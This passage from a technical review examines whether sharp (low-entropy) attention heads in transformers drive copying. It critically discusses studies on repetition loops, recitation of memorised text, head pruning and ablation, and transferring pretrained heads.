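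In their plots, Elhage and colleagues weight attention by the length of the value vectors. This avoids choosing a position in advance, because sink tokens tend to have the shortest value vectors in the text, wherever they are. If the first token's value vector is a hundredth as long as the others, the weighted attention of the pure sink in the table adds up to only 0.06, compared with about 1 for the previous-token head. That total is an upper limit on the length of the head's weighted average before its output matrix. Rescaling the weighted attention to sum to 1 would discard the total and make the sink look broad again, so the entropy needs to be read together with the size of the output.

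## Comparing texts: attention on repeated and memorised passages

If sharp attention helps a head copy, a copying head should attend more sharply when the text contains something to copy. Researchers can test this by running the same model on different texts, but few who have done so measured attention entropy.

A model may reproduce a passage because it appears earlier in the context, or because it appeared in the training data. Repeating a passage from the context is copying in the sense used so far, since a head can attend to the source. When a model recites its training data, the next word may not be in the context, in which case no head can attend to it. Sharp attention could still help, because a head can attend to one cue word and write a different word that its weights associate with it, as in "keep … in mind". Olsson and colleagues stress that induction heads, by contrast, search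 the context and do not store a table of which tokens usually follow which.

Learning to recite text may interfere with copying. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), models that overfitted a repeated part of their training data lost a disproportionate amount of their ability to copy text, and their prefix-matching scores also fell. In one two-layer model, a head with fixed word associations seems to have replaced the induction head entirely.

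It can be hard to tell from the output whether a model is continuing a pattern in its context or reciting a memorised passage. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) points out that a model can perfectly continue a repeating or counting sequence, such as a chapter index, that it never saw in training. A test that only checks for an exact match would count that sequence as memorised.

### Loops that arise by themselves and loops that a prompt sets up

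Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same words. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) studied such loops in Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model was given the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and always took the most likely next token, 82 per cent of the openings ended in a loop. Mahaut and Franzon built a second set of prompts by writing out each looping sequence twice, and the model continued the loop every time. This gave them cases where the model produced the same words after a natural opening and after an explicit repetition.

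Its confidence differed, however. After natural openings, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start. After the constructed prompts, the probability was low at first and rose steeply as the copies accumulated. (The paper also plots an entropy, but it is that of the next-token probabilities, not of attention.)

To find the heads involved, Mahaut and Franzon trained a map from each head's output to the vocabulary. They measured how strongly each head favoured the loop's next token over the most likely token that would break the loop. Two heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, L4H4 and L9H9, supported the loop in both conditions. L8H12 supported it only after natural openings, and L10H2 only after constructed prompts. Nearly all the other heads slightly supported natural loops. In the constructed condition, most heads were close to neutral, and a few favoured the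 loop-breaking token more strongly with each cycle.

After natural openings, L4H4 and L9H9 rose abruptly at the second cycle, when the context contained two copies of the sequence. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than copying starts a natural loop, and that the loop's own output then triggers copying. That would fit an induction head. But both heads weakened again in later natural cycles, so it isn't clear that they keep the loop going.

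Besides the origin of the loop, the conditions also differ in that natural openings contain other text the model can use. In the smallest model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. The largest model gave results similar to those of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but it was tested on only 1,000 sentences and at reduced numerical precision. These results don't show how sharply the heads attend.

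Other work also finds that repetition involves more than induction heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measured how each head in GPT-2 Small affects the next token in repeated random sequences. The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 were among the 20 heads with the largest contributions. Most of the heads known for copying names in another task also promoted the repeated token, and their negative counterparts suppressed it. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that individual neurons that respond to repetition in Gemma-2B were most common in two groups of layers that also had many induction heads, although sharing a layer is weak evidence that the two work together.

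### Natural and repeated text in GPT-2

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small respond to repetition. The paper first averages, over a large corpus, how much attention each head gives from one vocabulary item to another and what the head reads from each item. It then uses these averages to predict a head's output on any text, using only the tokens the text contains, not their order. A head's deviation is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its actual and predicted outputs. It is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

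In the repeated condition, each 128-token passage of web text appeared twice in a row, and the heads were measured only in the second copy. Four induction heads, L5H1, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, showed the largest increases of any heads, between 0.48 and 0.64. On natural text their deviations were in the lowest third, presumably because natural text seldom contains long repeats for them to match. In a related test on 500 doubled passages, the average deviation of all heads rose most at the tokens where repetition most improved the model's prediction.

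Deviation does not measure sharpness. An induction head that attends to the first token when it finds no match has an entropy close to zero with or without a match, so comparing deviations would detect the change in its output but comparing entropies would not. The GPT-2 result shows that induction heads respond strongly to repeated content, but not that they sharpen. The protein models are better evidence of sharpening, because their induction heads had higher peaks inside repeats.

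L2H7's deviation fell the most of any head on repeated text, from 0.395 to 0.166. This head usually attends most to the first token, and Adler and colleagues found that the exact share of attention it gives that token depends closely on the query's position. Because this share alters the head's output, the head passes on information about position, though a survey might class it as an idle sink.

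### One repeated word in different wordings

Repeating a whole passage changes many things at once, whereas *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) changed only the sentence before a repeated word. In one version, that sentence says a person may study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. The next sentence lists where she may go, but stops after "France or Spain or Germany or". Repeating "France" is natural here because each mention belongs to a different plan. In the control, the first sentence is a plain list that happens to mention France twice. People supplied the repeated word in 72.3 per cent of items in the first version and 28.2 per cent of the controls, and most of the 12 language models showed a similar contrast.

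The researchers examined nine heads in Llama-2-7B that earlier work had identified as the most important for repeating sentences. At the gap, these heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the opening sentence, but did not do so in the control. A separate patching experiment showed that the vector at one occurrence carries information about philosophy and the vector at the other carries information about mathematics, so a head could in principle distinguish them.

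Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the heads attend selectively to the occurrence that the context makes relevant. But ordinary pattern matching could explain much of this. Both the gap and the second "France" in the opening sentence follow "Germany or", whereas the control's opening sentence contains no "or". When the researchers reversed the pair to "France or Germany", the heads attended much less to "France", although the repetition makes just as much sense. People showed no significant effect of order. These heads therefore seem to rely heavily on matching the preceding words. The study reports average attention weights, which show where a head attends but not the entropy of its attention, and the researchers did not test what happens without the nine heads.

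### Attention while a model recites

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, by Aryan Chowdhury and Riza Batista-Navarro of the University of Manchester, compares attention on memorised text with attention on other text. The researchers count a sequence as memorised if a model, given the first k tokens and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduces the following k tokens exactly. They use k values of 16, 32 and 50. For each of two Pythia models, they took 20,000 sequences from a public list of memorised text. For GPT-2-XL, they searched a web corpus and found between 4,800 and 5,590 memorised sequences, depending on k. They compared these with equal numbers of sequences that the models did not reproduce.

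They expected recitation to involve saturation, meaning attention weights above 0.95. In theoretical work on heads as associative memories, a head that attends to one position can retrieve exactly what it has stored for that token, while one that attends broadly retrieves a blend. The table gives per-head averages for the two models whose attention they measured. They also removed many heads from each model, and the "pruned" rows describe the heads that remained.

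| Model | Heads | Entropy, memorised | Entropy, other | Saturated queries, memorised | Saturated queries, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 2.08 | 2.21 | 22,400 | 15,990 |
| Pythia-2.8B, pruned | 628 | 3.65 | 3.69 | 15,125 | 12,386 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 33,845 | 19,185 |
| GPT-2-XL, pruned | 471 | 3.53 | 3.43 | 23,565 | 17,836 |

In the full models, entropy on memorised text was lower by 0.1325 nats (6.0 per cent) in Pythia-2.8B and 0.0222 nats (1.7 per cent) in GPT-2-XL. The unit assumes natural logarithms, as the paper doesn't give the base. Saturation differed much more, with 1.40 times as many saturated queries on memorised text in Pythia-2.8B and 1.76 times as many in GPT-2-XL. Saturated queries are still rare. If the Pythia counts cover all 20,000 sequences, an average head saturates about 1.1 times in a memorised sequence and 0.8 times in a non-memorised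 one.

*AttenMIA* (2026), which presents a method for inferring whether a text was in a model's training data, reports a difference in the same direction. Attention was consistently more concentrated for texts from the training data than for other texts. However, a model cannot necessarily recite a text it was trained on.

### What else could make attention sharper

The entropies in the table are not normalised. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the same caveat for its own figures. This matters little when comparing memorised text with other text if the sequences are equally long, but it matters more when comparing the results with those of other studies.

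Predictability is a bigger problem. In GPT-2-XL, the top token led the runner-up by an average of 7.68 logits on memorised text and 2.02 on other text, which means odds of over 2,000 to 1 compared with about 7.5 to 1. In Pythia-2.8B, the margins were 8.79 and 2.01. The comparison is therefore between text that the model predicts with near certainty and less predictable text, and attention might be just as sharp on equally predictable text that the model had never seen. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call their account of the mechanism correlational and list a comparison matched for predictability as future work.

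*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* suggests that some of the memorised sequences may also contain repeats or counting patterns. The peaks could then come from induction heads copying from the context. Splitting the memorised set into sequences with and without internal repetition would test this.

It is also unclear where the saturated heads attend. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that these heads attend to the same position more often on memorised text, which they interpret as coordination towards the memorised continuation. But heads that attend to the first token also share a position. They do not mention excluding that token or report where the peaks fall, so some of the extra saturation could come from attention sinks.

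### Removing heads to suppress recitation

To find heads that a model can do without, the researchers attached an on-off switch to each head and left the model's weights unchanged. They trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the prediction error on either WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The training took no account of entropy or memorised text. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the WikiText results; lower perplexity is better.

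| Model | Heads left | Perplexity | Recited, 16-token prompt | Recited, 32-token prompt | Recited, 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| GPT-2-XL, pruned | 471 | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B, pruned | 628 | 7.32 | 4,726 | 2,875 | 4,770 |
| Pythia-2.8B, random | 628 | 18.30 | 5,365 | 4,326 | 4,661 |
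| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pruned | 650 | 6.73 | 4,221 | 3,500 | 4,202 |
| Pythia-6.9B, random | 650 | 17.20 | 4,905 | 4,751 | 4,310 |

Removing 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads cut the number of recited sequences by 91.5 per cent at a 32-token prompt and slightly improved perplexity. Removing 729 at random raised perplexity to 146.82. (The table omits the recitation counts for random pruning in GPT-2-XL. The paper gives identical counts for both benchmarks, although 471 heads remained in one case and 642 in the other, so at least one set is probably wrong.)

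In the Pythia models, random pruning suppressed recitation almost as much as targeted pruning did. Recitation therefore seems to depend mainly on how many heads remain, while the choice of heads determines whether the model still predicts ordinary text well. The sets of heads chosen with WikiText and LAMBADA differed, but removing either set reduced recitation substantially. This is evidence against the idea that a small group of sharp heads is responsible for recitation.

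The count of exact matches also exaggerates how much the model has forgotten. A sequence with one wrong token no longer counts as a match, so if errors were independent, an error rate of 7.4 per cent per token would reduce 5,540 recited sequences of 32 tokens to 473. The logit margins are also consistent with weakened recall. After pruning, the margin on memorised text fell to 3.86 in GPT-2-XL and 3.60 in Pythia-2.8B, which is still about twice the margin on other text. The improvement in perplexity is specific to the benchmark used for pruning, because the switches had in effect adapted the model to it.

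The surviving heads had much higher average entropy than the full set had before pruning. Removing low-entropy heads may explain part of this rise. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that it can't, since the switches ignored entropy, but the heads that can be removed without hurting benchmark performance may include many sinks, which have low entropy. Removal can't explain the whole rise, however. Even if every head removed from Pythia-2.8B had had an entropy of zero, the other 628 would have averaged 3.39 nats on memorised text before pruning, and they averaged 3.65 afterwards. At least 0.25 of the 1.57-nat rise must therefore come from changes in the surviving heads. In GPT-2-XL, the minimum is 0.29 of 2.26 nats.

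In the pruned GPT-2-XL, entropy is 0.105 nats higher on memorised text than on other text, which indicates less sharp attention, but each head saturates 1.32 times as often, which indicates sharper attention. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest the explanation is occasional peaks in otherwise diffuse heads, which could produce both results. For example, if one query in 50 drops from 3.5 nats to zero, the mean entropy falls by only 0.07 nats. If the other 49 rise by 0.18 nats each, the mean ends up about 0.11 nats higher.

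## Interventions: removing or altering heads in trained models

Attention may be sharper on memorised text only because that text is easier to predict. Comparing texts can't show whether this is the reason, since two texts differ in many ways. An intervention keeps the text fixed and changes only the head, by removing its output or replacing it with a different one. If the model's answer changes, the head contributed to that answer, at least for that text.

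However, removing almost any head does some damage, so an effect means little without a comparison. Random pruning of the Pythia models reduced recitation nearly as much as targeted pruning did. The damage also depends on depth, because a head in the first layer can influence every later layer, while one in the last layer can influence little besides the output. Researchers therefore compare the chosen heads with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. Otherwise, a set of heads could look important only because most of them are in early layers.

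The measured effect of removing a head can depend heavily on what replaces its output. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, removed four induction heads from GPT-2 Small and measured perplexity on short sentences. Setting the heads' outputs to zero raised perplexity by 151.5 per cent on sentences with a repeated word and by 212.2 per cent on sentences without one. Replacing each output with its average over other sentences changed perplexity by only 1.5 and −0.1 per cent, respectively. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore seems to have come from losing the part of the output that is the same for every text. The sentences also gave the induction heads little useful to copy. In "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", copying the word after the first "doctor" would wrongly predict "examined" after the second.

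If researchers choose which heads to remove or alter by entropy, or by another measure of attention spread, the intervention tests whether sharpness predicts what a head does. If they choose heads that copy, it shows what those heads contribute, but the result is evidence about entropy only if they also measure the heads' attention.

### Heads selected by the spread of their attention

In *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) select heads by entropy in CogVideoX, a transformer that generates video. They want to transfer motion, so that a new video follows the movement and layout of a reference video but shows what a text prompt describes. The heads attend between patches of the frames. Low-entropy heads tend to have sharply diagonal attention maps, so each patch attends mostly to its own location. The outputs of these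 heads also preserve the frame's layout.

The intervention copies the heads' value vectors from the reference video into the same heads while the model generates the new one. Jung and colleagues do this only in heads with an entropy below 7. When they used every head, the new video was noisy and picked up features of the original subject. The diagonal maps may explain why the selection helps. A head with a diagonal map writes each patch's value back to roughly the place it came from, so the injected values keep their arrangement. A diffuse head would blend values from all over the frame.

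But sharpness alone can't explain this, because a head that attended sharply to the wrong patches would have equally low entropy and would scramble the layout. The threshold is also lenient, since it is the median of the observed entropies and about half the heads pass it. If the researchers used natural logarithms, an entropy of 7 corresponds to an even spread over about 1,100 patches. For motion, which requires matching an object across frames, they select heads whose attention maps show diagonals between frames, rather than selecting by entropy. For each patch, they take the few patches in the other frame with the largest weights, then choose the one closest to the patch with the most similar content.

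Copying one item requires narrow attention, but counting may require broad attention. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to count the records of a certain kind in a long passage. They looked closely at two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which can either answer immediately or reason in writing first. When the models answered immediately, some heads spread their attention over most of the records at the position where the number was due. When the models reasoned first, they listed the records one by one, and some heads attended mainly to the next record to be listed.

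To score the broad heads, let M be the total attention that a head gives to the N records, and H the entropy of how that total divides among them. The broad retrieval score is

B = M × e^H / N.

A head that divides half its attention equally among ten records scores 0.5, and one that gives half to a single record scores 0.05. The targeted retrieval score is the share of attention on the next record to be listed. Because H covers only the records, a head with a high B can still have low entropy over the whole text. For example, a head that attends evenly to one token in each of ten records has a B of 1, but its normalised entropy over a text of 10,000 tokens is only 0.25.

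Heads that spread their attention over many items can strongly affect a model's output. Shan and colleagues chose these broad heads on one set of prompts and ablated them on another, only at the position where the model had to answer. Ablating 32 heads in Qwen shifted its count by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true number, compared with 4.0 per cent for random heads in the same layers. Ablating six heads in Gemma shifted its count by 24.7 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent for random heads.

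The comparison with random heads doesn't show that attending to all the records matters. Random heads probably give the records little attention, so the result shows only that attending to the records matters. A better control would use heads that give the records the same total attention but concentrate it on one or two. The figures also measure how far the count moved from the model's earlier answer, which was often already wrong.

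The depth of these heads raises another doubt. Most of the highest-scoring ones lie in layers 22 to 29 in Qwen and 30 to 36 in Gemma. The researchers also swapped the vectors at the records between a normal text and one with ordinary prose in place of the records. This hardly moved the count when they did it after layer 23 in Qwen or layer 18 in Gemma. Much of the information may therefore have left the records before most of the broad heads attended to them. (Another possibility is that the later layers reuse keys and values from earlier ones, as some models do.)

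Across 12 comparisons, reasoning in writing was 28 to 63 percentage points more accurate than answering directly. It also made the model's internal count clearer. With ten records in the text, a simple classifier could tell from Qwen's vectors how many records the model had listed so far in 98 per cent of cases. When the model answered directly, a classifier could tell from the vectors at the records how many had appeared so far in only 46 per cent of cases.

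A model that reasons first may benefit from narrower attention, since listing a record requires copying something from it, but it can also use the list it has written, and the comparison doesn't separate these two advantages. A drawback of narrow retrieval is that every step has to succeed. If each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, the model processes 20 records without error only about two-thirds of the time.

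Gupta and colleagues compared attention sharpness with causal effect at different depths in TabPFN-2.5. Ablating Head 2 had a larger peak effect than ablating either of the other two heads on both tasks. They conclude that Head 2's entropy and the patching results indicate the same active layers, but the agreement is only partial and does not extend to the ablation results.

| Task | Lowest entropy of Head 2 | Largest patching effect | Largest ablation effect |
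|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs, plus a third | Layer 6 | Layer 6 | Layer 0 |
| Square of the sum of 50 inputs | Layer 6 | Layer 13 | Layer 16 |

On the larger task, patching had its largest effect at layer 13, but Head 2's entropy was higher there (0.31) than at layer 6 (0.21) or layer 0 (0.24). Its attention at layer 13 was sharp only compared with the other two heads. Inserting the clean output at that layer also moved the prediction further from the clean answer, the opposite of the expected effect. The researchers report entropy for only five of the 18 layers, so even a match between the peaks in sharpness and patching effect would be weak evidence.

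Pruning offers a more direct test of whether sharpness predicts importance. If sharp heads matter most, one should be able to rank all the heads by entropy, remove the broadest first and lose little accuracy. *Greedy-Gnorm* compares entropy with a score based on gradients, in four models with a different classification task each. The gradient score multiplies together the sizes of the gradients for a head's query, key and value weights. After each removal, the method recalculates the scores of the remaining heads. With equal numbers of heads removed, this ranking preserved more accuracy than entropy in all four models. The table shows what the gradient ranking achieved. (The numbers of heads left follow from the paper's parameter counts.)

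| Model | Heads left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 27 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| ALBERT | 9 of 12, each shared by 12 layers | 84.48% | 77.76% |
| RoBERTa | 139 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 39 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |

The paper reports the entropy results only as curves, so the gap is hard to quantify. The comparison is also uneven, because the gradient scores are recalculated after each removal, while the entropy scores are computed once, on the full model. Recalculating both would show how much of the gap comes from the criterion itself.

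A more serious problem is that the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the entropy ranking. It describes low-entropy heads as the important ones, so the ordinary ranking should remove high-entropy heads first, but it says the reversed ranking does this. If the ordinary ranking removed the sharp heads first, its poor results would suggest that sharp heads are important. Entropy did worse than gradients on either reading, as one would expect of a measure that gives similar scores to attention sinks and previous-token heads.

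### Heads selected by what they copy

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of copying head. Token copiers reproduce the next token, whatever it is, while concept copiers copy a whole word or name, even one that spans several tokens. They looked for both kinds in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

To find concept copiers, the researchers wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens precedes a word such as "waxwing", which the model reads as "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w". A corrupted version replaces everything before the line break with other random tokens, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers then took one head's output just before the second "w" in the intact version and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted version. If this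 made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had carried information about more than the next token. The score for token copiers uses random tokens instead of a word and measures the effect on the next token.

The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Some heads made a random token two steps ahead more likely, but their largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words and names. Concept copiers therefore seem to carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

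The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token copiers attend to "window" and concept copiers to "ane". In Llama-2-7b, token-copying scores correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and concept-copying scores correlated with attention to the last token of the next word (0.44). Feucht and colleagues note that concept copiers' attention can spread over the word's tokens, because each partial word may already look like a unit. Concept copiers may therefore be less sharp than token copiers, although the study doesn't measure their entropy.

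The researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of each kind with averages from unrelated text, then gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or otherwise transform. Without its token copiers, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense tokens, but it could still translate and supply synonyms. Removing its concept copiers instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. It could copy English words in both cases, presumably because either kind of head is enough.

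This pattern makes up for some of the missing controls. If removing token copiers simply did more general damage, it should have harmed translation too. But the two sets aren't matched by layer. Concept copiers are mostly in the early-middle layers, while token copiers are more scattered and more often late. The separation was also less clear in Pythia-6.9b and weaker for single-token words.

Removing token copiers can also make a model paraphrase. With 32 of them ablated, Llama-2-7b copied a literary sentence but left out "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent but more compact expression. The concept copiers probably still supply the meaning, but the model then has to choose among several wordings that fit. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because that number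 produced paraphrases without stopping the copying entirely.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, change what a head copies while barely changing its attention. In their task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models tend to rank the repeated name, "John", higher. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher in only 31.7 per cent of prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text were still improving.

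The researchers first looked for the heads behind this error. They replaced the output of one head at a time, selected the heads whose replacement shifted the model's output toward the correct name, and fixed this set before testing it on new prompts. They then replaced only the value vectors that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, using vectors from a prompt with a different name there. The text stayed the same, and the attention weights could change only indirectly, through the effects of earlier heads in the set. In all four models, the heads' support moved from the repeated name to the new one. If the heads had merely responded to repetition, they would have kept promoting the repeated name.

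| Model | Heads altered | Change in logit of the repeated name | Change in logit of the new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, separately trained | 12 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| Pythia 160M | 21 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

This is strong evidence that the heads copy the name's identity. Entropy can't provide such evidence, because it depends only on the attention weights.

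Dahiya and Blondin also built 200 control sets for each of the two 160-million-parameter models. Each control set had the same number of heads as the chosen set, from the same layers. They matched the heads on how much they attended to each name, how large their outputs were, how directly they promoted the repeated name and how well their value vectors distinguished between names. They appear to have used these controls to test replacing whole outputs, not value vectors alone.

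In the official model, replacing the chosen heads raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 1.092, while no control set raised it by more than 0.056. Attention to the names therefore can't explain the effect by itself. However, the control heads may not always have been close matches, because each layer has only 12 heads, and layers 4 and 9 each contained four of the chosen heads.

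In the separately trained model, the chosen heads' lead over the controls almost disappeared, with an improvement of 0.319 against 0.316 for the best control set. On a stricter measure, where the correct name must also gain on an unrelated third name, the best control set did better than the chosen heads, with 0.250 against 0.240. The chosen set still ranked at about the 99th percentile, but some other heads with similar properties did about as well. The larger models have no matched controls of this kind.

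In another test, the researchers took the total attention that each copying head gave to the two mentions of the repeated name and divided it equally between them, which cannot lower the entropy. In seven comparisons across model sizes and stages of training, the average effect on the stricter measure differed by less than 0.02 from the effect with the original division. This fits the theoretical point that a head can copy one item from several places. But the test is weak if the heads already divided their attention about equally, and some of the uncertainty intervals extend beyond 0.02.

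The study also followed the head that most suppresses the repeated name in each fully trained model. In the 410-million-parameter model, this head's attention to the second mention rose from 0.062 at step 2,000 to 0.722 at step 3,000. Its direct contribution to the name's logit was then only −0.246. By the end of training, its attention had fallen by more than half, to 0.336, but its contribution had grown more than eightfold, to −2.105. Copying its final query, key, value and output weights into the model at step 2,000 closed 67.9 per cent of the gap between the early and final preference for the correct name. In the other two official models, the same procedure closed 35.3 and 40.5 per cent.

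### Detecting repetition without a dominant peak

Some heads find recurring content without giving most of their attention to it. Balogh searched GPT-2 Small for heads that attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, and compared them to Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item has appeared before, with occasional false alarms. Three heads in the first two layers qualified. On average, they gave between 0.45 and 0.48 of their attention to the earlier occurrence, and less than 0.01 to a random earlier position when the word was new.

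A fourth head seemed to detect repeated words until Balogh fixed the length of the text and varied only the number of different words in it. That head attended to the earlier text whether or not the current word had appeared there. In the same test, two of the other three heads gave false alarms for at most 4 per cent of new words, even when the text had 180 different words. The third is a poor detector in all but the shortest texts, because it gave false alarms for 62.7 per cent of new words when the text had only five different words and for all of them when it had 50.

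These heads are some evidence against the idea that finding a match requires a weight close to 1. But it isn't clear that their attention is broad, since Balogh didn't measure its entropy. If eight positions are visible and one has a weight of 0.478, the normalised entropy can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.82. The low end is plausible, because a head that matches identical words should also match the current word with itself, and might then split nearly all its attention between two positions.

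It is also unclear whether these heads copy anything. Balogh conjectures that where they attend matters more than what they write, but did not test their OV circuits or their effect on the repeated word's logit. Their attention pattern matches the first step of pointer arithmetic, the position-based method of induction in GPT-2, so they could help induction heads copy the word without copying it themselves.

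Removing the heads doesn't show that they specialise in repetition, either. Balogh ablated all four original candidates together, including the one that later failed the control. Replacing their outputs with averages raised perplexity by 9.3 per cent on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0 per cent on sentences without one. The difference between these effects was −3.7 percentage points, compared with an average of −0.5 for ten random selections of heads from the same layers. Setting the outputs to zero instead raised perplexity by 14.3 per cent on sentences with a repeated word and barely changed it on the others, but the controls for this version varied so widely that the result is hard to interpret. Balogh therefore relies on the averages, which suggest that the heads also help the model process words that have not yet appeared in the text.

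## Training experiments: transferring sharp heads, forcing sharpness and withholding copying

Ablation measures what a trained model loses without certain heads, but not whether the model needed sharp heads to learn the task. Training experiments can address this because researchers choose the heads' initial weights and what the training rewards. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) makes an unusually direct comparison of low- and high-entropy heads by transferring selected heads from one model to another and then training the second model on a task.

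### Abstract data before the real task

Jiang and colleagues first train a small transformer on procedural data, meaningless sequences generated by a simple algorithm. In STACK, the input is a series of operations that put a symbol on top of a pile or take the top one off, and the model must list what remains, from top to bottom. In IDENTITY, the model must copy a random sequence exactly. It must copy the sequence in reverse order in REVERSE, without duplicates in SET, and without one named symbol in DELETE. In UNION, it must merge two sequences and drop the duplicates. Another kind of data consists of correctly nested brackets.

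They then train the model on a different task. In HAYSTACK, the input is 30 marker-value pairs followed by one of the markers, and the model must output that marker's value. An induction circuit would solve this. In ADDITION, the model must add two five-digit numbers. The models have two layers of four heads each, and their vectors have only 16 dimensions.

Without pretraining, accuracy was 11.3 per cent on HAYSTACK and 59.1 per cent on ADDITION. The table gives accuracy after pretraining, in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Attention only" means the researchers kept the pretrained attention layers and reset the other weights.

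| Procedural data | HAYSTACK, all weights | HAYSTACK, attention only | ADDITION, all weights | ADDITION, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STACK | 55.2 | 98.9 | 62.3 | 56.2 |
| IDENTITY | 18.8 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 69.7 |
| REVERSE | 33.3 | 98.6 | 46.1 | 60.9 |
| SET | 18.9 | 88.9 | 53.4 | 81.1 |
| DELETE | 52.6 | 91.8 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| UNION | 9.8 | 11.7 | 48.6 | 59.8 |
| Nested brackets (4 kinds for HAYSTACK, 16 for ADDITION) | 98.3 | 11.6 | 87.8 | 59.2 |

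For five kinds of pretraining data, transferring only the attention layers raised HAYSTACK accuracy to about 89 per cent or more, and transferring the other pretrained weights as well reduced it. UNION also requires copying, but its attention layers did not help on HAYSTACK, so learning to copy isn't enough to produce attention that transfers. The bracket data helped only when all the weights were transferred.

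The benefits also depend on the task. SET's attention layers raised accuracy from 82.7 to 98.1 per cent on sorting ten numbers, but lowered it from 76.4 to 54.4 per cent on addition with the digits reversed.

### Transferring the three sharpest heads

Jiang and colleagues measured each head's average entropy after the second stage of training. In a model that had learned STACK and then HAYSTACK, five of the eight heads had an entropy close to 0.8 nats, which is what attention spread evenly over about two positions would give. The other three were around 3.0 nats, or about 20 positions. This suggests two groups rather than a continuum, but the evidence is limited to eight heads in one small model.

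They then repeated the second stage with only three of the pretrained heads, either the three with the lowest entropy or the three with the highest. Over ten runs, the three sharpest heads did as well as the full set of pretrained heads, and in some cases better. The three broadest did about as well as no pretrained attention at all. (The paper gives these accuracies only in a chart.)

The three broad heads may have learned very little, however. A HAYSTACK input has 61 tokens, and a head that attends uniformly at every query would have an average entropy of 3.16 nats. The paper doesn't specify whether the reported entropies are averages over all queries, but if they are, heads at 3.0 nats attend almost as evenly as untrained ones. The experiment would then compare heads that had learned something with heads that hadn't, and it would provide little evidence about broad heads that do useful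 work, such as those that help a model count records.

The choice of heads is also less informative than it seems, because five of the eight heads are sharp. Of the 56 possible sets of three, 55 contain at least one sharp head, and the only exception is the three broadest heads. A random set of three would have been a useful control. If it had done nearly as well as the three sharpest, as it might have, the result would show only that the model needs a sharp head or two.

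The researchers also picked the heads after the second stage, when they already knew which ones had become sharp on the new task. A head may have become sharp because it was useful for that task, so the result doesn't show that entropy measured before the second stage would identify the heads worth keeping.

They also did not test whether the sharp heads copy. Some probably do on HAYSTACK, because the answer is always a token from the input. Three heads would be enough to include a previous-token head and an induction head, if the three came from both layers.

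The comparison of individual heads covers only these tiny models. In larger models (about 124 million parameters), transferring only the attention layers worked best for computer code without comments, while transferring only the MLP layers worked better for ordinary English. Sharp heads from procedural data may therefore matter less for natural language than HAYSTACK suggests.

### Forcing heads to be sharp

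To test whether sharpness itself caused the improvement, Jiang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on HAYSTACK with a penalty that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8 nats, the average of the three heads they had transferred from the STACK model. The model with forced heads did substantially worse than the one with pretrained heads. The researchers conclude that low entropy is a side effect of what the pretrained heads learned and not the cause of the improvement.

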